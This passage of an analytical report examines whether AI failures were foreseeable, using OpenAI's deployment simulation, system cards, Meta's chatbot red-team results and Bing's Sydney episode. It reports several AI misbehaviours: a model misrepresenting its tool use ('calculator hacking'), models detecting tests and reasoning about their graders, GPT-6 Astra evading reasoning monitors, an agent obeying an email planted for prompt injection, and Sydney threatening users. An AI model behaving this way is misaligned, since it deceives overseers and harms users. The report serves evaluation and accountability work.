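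A model can become easier to forecast by failing more often. A version of the method without safeguards improved the forecasts, but the highest chance that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. The main method therefore applies a correction only if it would lower the risk score of the task concerned.

With this safeguard, the squared forecast error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks became far less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, but training the agent to perform better did about as well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and most of the tasks were artificial, so it is too early to call this a precaution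 that every developer should take. But the results suggest that how foreseeable the extent of a failure is depends partly on how a developer trains its model, as well as on how thoroughly it tests.

### Replaying old conversations to a new model

A developer with an existing product can draw many realistic test questions from its users' past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who all work at OpenAI, used such conversations to predict how new versions of ChatGPT would behave. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

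1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Another model, working from fixed instructions, counts how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
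5. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, help with self-harm, invented facts and lying about tool use. They left out business customers, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

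The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour and existed for nine of the categories. When the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Challenging Prompts.

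Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Nine of the 13 cases involved earlier models, which the researchers analysed after release. In three of its six errors, Challenging Prompts predicted no change because it found no extremist content in either model. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but its advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest.

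Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the researchers compared the simulation's predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the simulation had no advantage, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about two-thirds of the time.

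GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor, which explains much of this result. The simulation did better than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. Developers who assume no change also get no warning of behaviours that the previous model never displayed, and the average score doesn't reflect this weakness.

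The team publicly registered its first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release it improved the simulation, and on 20 April it registered the new forecasts used in the published results. According to the researchers, nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The new forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but they did not exist in that form when OpenAI decided to launch, which matters to anyone citing them as proof of foresight.

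The researchers later found and corrected two mistakes, including a copying error that had made the simulation look better than it was. The p-value was 0.20 before the corrections, so fixing the mistakes weakened their own case. OpenAI employees published a result so unflattering to their method, which counts in the study's favour, but outsiders cannot repeat the work because only OpenAI has the conversations.

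### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts involved what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the problem more than tripled when the forecast was for a fall of about 85%.

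OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking by then and was tracking it, so it had foreseen the kind of failure but badly misjudged its extent. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. They checked this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation and comparing the rates with those in real use. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the different software they used to generate the replies, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, better engineering could have made the extent foreseeable too, but they made the 2.5 estimate after seeing the results.

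Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI was not looking for it. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release using conversations with the previous model, ran their automated audit on the replies, and reported that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before launch. If so, this kind of failure was foreseeable, even though nobody had foreseen it and no existing test covered it.

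The evidence is one detection of one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers knew when they ran the audit that there was something to find. An automated audit is less prone to hindsight bias than a human reader, but people still chose how to set it up and which of its findings to take seriously. Williams and colleagues describe the evidence as limited. A stronger test would be to run the audit before several launches, publish everything it flagged, and count how many of the warnings came true and how many new problems it missed.

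OpenAI had the conversations and the computing power to run such an audit in November 2025, and replaying old messages to a new model is a simple idea. But some of the same researchers did not publish related work on testing with production conversations until December 2025, and the method was still changing in April 2026. The case that OpenAI should have caught calculator hacking is therefore weaker than the case that it could have.

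Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the same test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to each of three GPT-5 models. The rates predicted from this public data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions from the public data were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons. So a critic without access to a company's records could have predicted some changes in ordinary chat, though with much less confidence than the company.

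### What these tests miss

Even a very large simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 9.5 percent chance of containing it. When they audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour. By their calculation, this rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any new kind that occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies, but not rarer kinds. The calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

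Old conversations don't show how people will use a new tool. Even familiar tools are hard to simulate when their results depend on files or websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judging model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without these resources. Imitating existing tools therefore seems feasible, but there are no records to work from when a tool is completely new.

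Usage can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as world events or the school year. In the OpenAI data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the product during that time. The method also requires conversations from an earlier release, so the developer of a first product cannot use it in this form.

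Some harms develop over months. In *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Williams and Scurrell, two university researchers not involved in the OpenAI study, argue that emotional dependence and the loss of skills build up gradually and are "undetectable in principle via static pre-release content rubrics". They do not measure this, but their argument is persuasive for tests that grade one reply at a time, as OpenAI's simulation does. That simulation included a category for replies that encourage emotional reliance, but a grader looking at a single reply cannot tell whether the user has stopped seeing friends. The argument does not show that only general release could reveal such harms, because a developer could first follow a few hundred volunteers for several months. Whether it should have done so depends on the downsides of delaying release and on how much reason it had to suspect a problem.

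The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between the results of tests before deployment and performance in the real world. It attributes the gap partly to tests that do not measure what they are supposed to, and partly to the variety of uses, which no set of tests can cover. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023.

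One of their examples is a study of models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well as other models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. But researchers found these errors by comparing models in a study designed to look for them, and a developer could have made the same comparison before release, so the example shows only that standard tests were inadequate.

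Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. To measure how easy this distinction is, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it which came from an evaluation. It classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a standard name.

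A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one, so the researchers examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out before answering. In tests designed to detect scheming or cheating, it reasoned about how it was being monitored or graded in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real conversations. Automated monitors also flagged such thoughts as influencing its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployment. The model may therefore have behaved well because it thought it was being tested, which makes a clean result from such a test weaker evidence than the number of runs would suggest.

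In the replayed conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. A developer with a large archive of conversations can now run tests that a model rarely recognises as tests, which makes it harder to defend a launch that relied only on exam-like tests. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023, no developer had shown that such tests would work.

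## What do system cards and red-team findings show about what was known?

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. Some of its contents come from red-team reports, in which testers record what they tried and how the model responded. After a public failure, these documents are often the quickest way to find out whether the developer had already identified the problem.

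OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers tested the model between March and June 2024, focusing on its new voice features. Ten started with an early version, and 65 tested the final candidates in the phone app. OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable tests and listed safeguards beside the main risks.

The GPT-4o system card reports that, in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI therefore restricted it to preset voices and added a program that stops the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful change. If users had later complained that ChatGPT was copying their voices, the card would have shown that OpenAI had foreseen the problem, and the dispute would have been about whether it had tested the safeguard well enough.

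### Dated statements by the developer

A document written before the launch is free of hindsight and does not depend on anyone's memory. A published system card also shows that the organisation, not just one tester, knew about a problem. If the card describes the failure, the company cannot easily call it unimaginable later.

A system card's date needs checking against the model's release date. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card on 8 August 2024, after it had released a text-only version of the model. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, also did their testing after that release, so their results are not evidence of what OpenAI knew when the text version came out.

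Developers also revise cards after publication. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after launching its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected some health-test results in the model's card because it had set up the original test incorrectly. A reviewer who wants to know what OpenAI believed at launch needs the earlier version of the card.

### Long lists and missing findings

A long enough list of general risks will cover almost any later failure. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), published about a year before ChatGPT's release, includes the risk that people will rely too much on a chatbot that seems human. It labels this an "anticipated risk" but leaves open how likely it is and when it would become a serious concern. A critic could quote that passage after almost any case in which someone trusted a chatbot too much. The passage proves that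 researchers knew of the general danger, but a developer could not have used it to decide which product to hold back.

If a system card lists forty risks in equally general terms and one of them comes true, quoting only that entry makes the developer seem to have predicted the failure. The full list shows that the developer had not singled out that risk from the other thirty-nine.

Cards also leave things out. OpenAI called the GPT-4o card an "end-to-end safety assessment", but the card describes the risks it lists as illustrative and non-exhaustive. A problem's absence from a card is therefore poor evidence that the developer was unaware of it. For example, OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about the April 2025 GPT-4o update only after releasing the update.

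A reassuring score in a system card can also mean little. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 card that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes.

### Five questions to ask of a disclosure

A disclosure is strong evidence that the developer foresaw a particular failure if it answers these questions:

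- What would the system do wrong?
- Under what conditions would it happen?
- Whom would it affect?
- How often would it happen?
- Which safeguard was the developer relying on?

The pharmacy chain could have answered all five questions by writing that its medicines chatbot gave bad advice to 5 of 2,000 trial customers, each of whom had missed a dose and insisted on taking two tablets, and that a new filter now blocks such advice. Writing only "The chatbot may give inaccurate information" would have answered almost none of them.

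The documented behaviour and conditions show whether the developer had identified this kind of failure, and the documented frequency and people affected show whether it had also estimated the extent. The safeguard shows how the developer justified the launch, but not whether it foresaw the failure.

To limit hindsight bias, readers should write down a specific description of the failure before they open the document, or have someone who doesn't know about the failure mark the entries specific enough to test.

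Four disclosures show how much the evidence of what a company knew can vary. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card discussed users who become emotionally attached to the chatbot. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, it warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI in a web page or email. An internal Meta report measured how often a chatbot failed tests involving harm to minors and other dangerous content. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

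| | GPT-4o: attachment | Atlas: prompt injection | Meta: chatbot tests | Astra: monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Attachment, but not support for delusions | Following an attacker's instructions | Failures in several categories of harmful content | Hiding misbehaviour from monitors |
| Conditions | Voice, memory, long use | Hidden text in pages or emails | Red-team prompts | Mainly when told to evade monitors |
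| People affected | Users in general, with lonely people as possible beneficiaries | Users, especially when logged in to accounts | Minors, in some of the tests | Not specified |
| Frequency | None | None | Failure rates in tests | No rate for ordinary use |
| Safeguard | Further study only | Several, admittedly incomplete | Cancelled launch, according to Meta | Model training and monitoring |

### Emotional reliance on GPT-4o

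OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in a chapter on possible effects on society, separately from the risks for which it listed safeguards. Some early testers had talked as if they were forming a bond with the model, for instance by telling it "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks appeared benign but wanted to study the longer-term effects. It suggested that a humanlike voice could strengthen such bonds, and that a model that remembers personal details could make people dependent on it.

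Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that testers of the voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The remark quoted in OpenAI's card is more neutral. Neither remark is strong evidence, since people may say such things half in jest at the end of a job.

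Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The chatbot's errors went well beyond inviting affection. For example, it told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The card's passage on attachment does not mention a chatbot that confirms delusions, so OpenAI had described only part of what went wrong.

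The passage also wrongly emphasised voice mode. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Voice mode made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes. Those who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst outcomes, though this does not show that heavy use caused their problems.

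OpenAI could have learned this before general release by running such a study. But the study would probably have missed the most severe cases. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate a group of 981 people would contain fewer than one such person on average.

The card was a weak warning to users because it contained no advice they could act on. The best argument for leaving the risk with users is that adults should be free to choose their own companions and a chatbot may comfort someone who is lonely. Some OpenAI employees had made a similar argument in 2020 about an app that offered artificial friends.

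The case against OpenAI is that it wrote down the risk but launched without a specific safeguard. OpenAI can reply that the early signs were mild and that it began a proper study within months. That is a fair defence of the launch, but a weaker defence of what the company did afterwards. In early 2025, it was still not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that OpenAI created an evaluation for emotional reliance only in October 2025, 14 months after raising the subject in the GPT-4o card.

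### Prompt injection in the Atlas browser

OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent mode in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user, including on websites where the user is logged in. On launch day, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that hidden instructions in a page or email could make the agent steal data or take actions the user did not intend. OpenAI had spent thousands of hours red teaming the agent, but wrote that "our safeguards will not stop every attack" and advised users to weigh the tradeoffs.

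OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure before it launched Atlas. Its *Operator System Card* (January 2025) listed prompt injection as one of three specific areas of risk for an earlier agent. The day after the Atlas launch, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reported that researchers soon showed that hidden text in Google Docs could hijack the browser. The site had seen no reports of wide exploitation against real users.

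OpenAI gave no frequency at launch, but it did publish rates for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in an average of 3.77 percent of attempts in OpenAI's tests. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rate of real break-ins also depends on how often agents encounter malicious text, which these tests do not measure.

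OpenAI continued to find new attacks after the launch, some of them through its own testing. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to search for weaknesses in the agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the instructions in the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI discovered this attack without help from the public, although it might not have had the AI attacker ready by the October launch.

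The disclosure arguably shifts some responsibility to users. OpenAI warned them before they used the product, let them choose whether to use agent mode, and offered a logged-out mode in which the agent cannot use their accounts. People accept similar risks when they open email attachments.

The opposing argument is that users are badly placed to judge an attack they cannot see. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, considered it unfair to leave such security decisions to almost any user. He also tried a safeguard meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away, but it did not seem to activate on either the code-hosting site GitHub or an online bank. Meanwhile, OpenAI was inviting people to delegate routine tasks to the agent and advising them to monitor it as it worked.

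A user who has read the warning can accept some risk to their own accounts, but not on behalf of a colleague whose private email is in their inbox. OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that it knowingly accepted the risk when it chose to launch.

### Meta's tests of chatbots and minors

Meta's red-team results came out through a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in 2023 over child safety on its social media platforms and later sought records about its AI chatbots. Meta objected that it could not produce them in time for trial. Torrez won that dispute at a hearing in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

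Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, then testified about an internal report of 6 June 2025. According to the news article *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, he said the chatbot failed 66.8 percent of tests involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8 percent of those on suicide and self-harm. A page from his university, NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, puts the highest failure rate at 67 percent. Red teamers choose prompts likely to cause trouble, so these figures do not measure how often teenagers' conversations went wrong.

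Meta and McCoy disagree about which product the report describes. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that Meta "did not launch this product" because the tests had revealed concerns. McCoy testified that the report showed the product's outcomes "when it was deployed".

If Stone is right, Meta found the problem and chose not to take the risk, so red teaming served its purpose. The results would still have been a warning about any other Meta chatbot that used the same model and safeguards. If McCoy is right, Meta knew about the failures while people were using the product.

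Part of the dispute concerns Meta AI Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots that Meta introduced in July 2024, eleven months before the report. Even if his account is correct, the report cannot show what Meta knew at that launch, though it could show that Meta later learned of a problem and kept the product available. To decide between the two accounts, a reviewer would need to know which version Meta tested and when, if ever, it released that version.

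A confidential report cannot shift responsibility to users because it doesn't warn them. Elsewhere in the case, Meta relied on public warnings. *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer claimed the company had repeatedly told parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he told the jury. The strongest version of the argument is that no large platform can promise perfect safety, and that an honest warning leaves parents free to decide.

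The state argued that Meta's public claims about safety misrepresented what the company knew, and the jury found against Meta. The lawsuit was mainly about Meta's social media platforms, so the verdict does not settle the dispute over the chatbot report. But the state's argument is also persuasive for chatbots, because a parent who reads that safeguards sometimes fail would not guess that they had failed two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation.

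### Harder-to-monitor reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers use automated monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that this monitoring was less dependable for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

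OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to avoid detection, and that other tests suggested Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools.

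Some of this reassurance may depend on the model's written reasoning, which has become a weaker check. If the monitors partly rely on that reasoning, a model that reveals less in it could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs ways to check models beyond their written reasoning. A reviewer would want to know how many of the flags came from Astra's actions alone.

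Ordinary users can do almost nothing with this information. Business customers can limit the files and accounts they let the model reach, so the case for shifting some responsibility is strongest for them. But OpenAI runs the monitors and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. In its favour, it published an unwelcome result along with its reasons, so outsiders can dispute the decision. A critic can answer that the people who might be harmed had no say in that decision.

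Reviewers can score this disclosure now and compare the result with any later failure. If Astra causes harm that its monitors missed because its reasoning concealed the problem, OpenAI could not credibly claim that this kind of failure was unforeseen. Whether its extent was foreseen would still be debatable, because the overview contains no estimate of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

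## What does an internal warning prove once it becomes public?

Internal warnings usually become public against the developer's wishes, when an employee leaks a message or a lawyer obtains it for a court case. Both are much more likely after something has gone wrong. Few people would leak a colleague's worried email about a launch that went smoothly. The public therefore sees many of the warnings that came before failures but almost none of those that came before successful launches.

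To judge what a warning proves, a reviewer needs to know the base rate, which is the share of all launches, good and bad, that draw a similar warning.

### When most launches draw a warning

Suppose an industry launches 1,000 products and 100 of them fail. Somebody inside the company had expressed a general worry, such as "this isn't ready", before 90 of the failures, but also before 540 of the 900 successes. Of the 630 launches that drew a warning, only about 14 percent failed. A manager who received one should therefore have raised the estimated risk of failure from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

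Specific warnings can be much stronger evidence. Suppose testers named a fault and showed how to reproduce it before 50 of the failures and 45 of the successes. Then 53 percent of those 95 launches failed.

| | Before 100 failures | Before 900 successes | Chance of failure, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General worry | 90 | 540 | 14 percent |
| Specific fault | 50 | 45 | 53 percent |

These results follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Before considering any warning, the odds of failure are 1 to 9. The rule multiplies those odds by how often the warning appears before failures, divided by how often it appears before successes. For the general worry, this ratio is 90 percent over 60 percent, or 1.5, which gives odds of 1.5 to 9. For the specific fault, it is 50 percent over 5 percent, or 10, which gives odds of 10 to 9.

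The specific warning is better evidence, even though it came before fewer failures, because it so rarely came before successes. A journalist who looks only at failures cannot see this. The journalist finds a general worry before 90 out of 100 failures and concludes that managers keep ignoring warnings that come true, while the managers remember hundreds of similar warnings that no failure followed.

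The absence of a warning can also be informative. Of the 370 launches without a general worry, only 10 (2.7 percent) failed. In a company whose staff worry about most launches, a manager learns more when nobody is worried about a launch than when someone is.

Several warnings together can be strong evidence if people reached them independently. Five independent general worries, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the risk from 10 percent to about 46 percent. If four of the five people were repeating what the fifth had told them, the risk would hardly rise above 14 percent.

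A company could find its real figures by counting the warnings in its files for all its launches. Outsiders can't do this, so a company that defends itself by claiming it gets such warnings all the time should produce some of the other warnings.

The base-rate argument can justify a decision to launch, but it does not support a claim that nobody could have known. If a tester described the failure in writing before the launch, someone in the organisation had foreseen it, even if many other testers' warnings were wrong.

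### Signals, noise and cheap checks

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter similarly argued that American officials had plenty of relevant information before Japan attacked the US fleet in 1941, but failed to pick it out from a mass of irrelevant or misleading material. She called the useful pieces signals and the rest noise. For example, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu where ships lay in the harbour, but Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in other ports. After the attack, hindsight bias made the Honolulu request look like an obvious warning.

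Critics can reply that a weak warning may still oblige a company to check. Suppose that a failure would cost $10 million and that a $20,000 test would catch the fault half the time, early enough to fix it for almost nothing. If a general worry puts the risk at 14 percent, the test saves about $700,000 on average, so the company should run it. The same worry would not justify a three-month launch delay that costs $5 million, even if the delay were certain to prevent the failure, because it would save only $1.4 million on average. A specific warning that puts the risk at 53 percent would justify the delay, since the average saving would rise to $5.3 million.

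The weakness of this reply is that testing every warning can cost more than the failure itself. If a launch draws 200 vague warnings and each needs its own $20,000 test, the tests cost $4 million, while the company expects to lose $1.4 million from a failure. A vague warning also gives little idea of what to test. But a manager can always ask the person who raised it what they saw, which takes a few minutes and may turn a general worry into a specific one. If the company neither delayed the launch nor asked, its decision is harder to defend than if it had asked and found nothing.

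### What gives a warning weight

Six details help a reviewer to weigh a warning:

- *Date.* The message should predate the launch by long enough for someone to act on it.
- *Specificity.* The writer should describe the behaviour and its conditions well enough for a colleague to write a test.
- *Evidence.* A transcript or a failure count is worth more than a hunch, especially if others can reproduce it.
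- *Recipient.* Somebody with the power to order a test or delay the launch should have received the warning.
- *Remedy proposed.* Managers can weigh the cost of a particular filter or an extra week of testing. "Slow down" is advice that someone could give before any launch.
- *Response given.* The recipient may have investigated, given reasons for going ahead, or ignored the message.

An internal warning's date, specificity and evidence mostly show whether the failure was foreseeable. Who received the warning and how they responded have more to do with who is at fault. The remedy matters to both questions, because a failure that somebody foresaw may still have been too expensive to prevent.

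The pharmacist's ticket about double doses would do well on most of these points. It came three weeks early and described the bad advice and the insistent customer who triggers it. If a manager had read it, repeated the test 200 times without a failure and written down why the launch could go ahead, the company would have foreseen the failure and still taken reasonable care.

### What Bing's chatbot did

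Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Within days it was arguing with and insulting users. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape its search-engine confines and declared its love for him. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) reports that another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, used a similar defence that month, telling Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab".

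Mehdi's statement is true, but it doesn't show that this fault was undiscoverable. Scott made that stronger claim, but a post on Microsoft's support forum contradicts at least the conclusion people might draw from it.

### The forum post of 23 November 2022

Eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India posting as Deepa Gupta complained on the forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed."

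Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noted that the post predates even the release of ChatGPT and shows the same arguing and gaslighting that users saw in February. The forum has since closed, but an archived copy of the thread remains. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, describes another exchange in the thread, dated 5 December, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk now owned it.

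Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify the transcripts. But in November, someone outside the test could not easily have invented a style of abuse that thousands of people would recognise in February. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

The post was an early and specific warning, and it included a transcript. One user in the thread wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The warning fell short in who received it and how they responded. According to the news site Semafor, a customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

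Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked in his newsletter whether Microsoft had known in November "how crazy this thing could get". The thread shows only that a user told Microsoft about the problem and that the employee who replied did not grasp what the user meant. By the oil industry's standard, the risk was still Unknown because no manager had documented it.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concludes that Microsoft was either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. The article notes that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened to expose it. The transcript is therefore a poor guide to how the chatbot treated polite users, but people swear at software, and a tester could have done the same.

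### Who claimed that nobody had complained?

A reader comment on a post by Marcus includes a statement that seems to clear Microsoft. The commenter quotes an unnamed person as calling the problem "a genuine surprise" because Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Asked which markets, the person answers that they were mostly India and Indonesia.

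The speaker was Mikhail Parakhin, then Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services. Semafor reports that he wrote those words on Twitter and later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

The correction deserves more trust than the original claim because it went against Microsoft's interest. It also means that Parakhin had evidence only that his team hadn't noticed any complaints, not that nobody had complained. Suppose 1 in 100 users who received an abusive reply complained, and staff noticed half of those complaints. After 100 abusive conversations, there would still be about a 61 percent chance that the team had noticed no complaints.

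In the quoted comment, Parakhin also said his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues", meaning responsible AI. If so, the team was not looking for hostility towards users. This makes his surprise more believable, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, which was already running a trial and could have searched the transcripts for insults.

Semafor's writer thought executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but blamed them for forgetting that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft's Tay had done so on Twitter in 2016, posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Scott described Tay as a catalysing event for the company. Still, Tay is a fairly general precedent. It gave Microsoft good reason to test how a chatbot reacts to hostile users, but not to expect one that would threaten users or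 declare its love for them.

### Which model did Microsoft test in India?

Microsoft described the chatbot it tested in India as based on "earlier models". If that is right, Gupta's post was weaker evidence about the product launched in February, since a new model may not share the faults of an old one. For the same reason, Parakhin's quiet year of testing an older model could not show that the new one was safe. But even an indirect warning was enough reason to run a test that required little effort on the new model.

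Later reports suggest that at least some of the Indian tests used GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing. In June 2024, the New York Times published an account (reprinted in the NZ Herald) by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began testing in India in 2022 without approval from the "deployment safety board", a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models. He claimed that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

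This would be the most damaging evidence in the case, because the reports would have reached the people whose job was to act on them. But Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. He was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which suggests only that he was sincere.

A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it. In a description of its safety policies, Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

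Windows Central summarises a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. Madhyamam is a regional Indian outlet and the point is important, so Microsoft's own statement would be better evidence. If the report is accurate, Shaw's denial was wrong about the model, but Kokotajlo could still be wrong about the reports to the board. Minutes of the board's meetings from late 2022, if they exist, could settle that.

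### OpenAI's reported advice to slow down

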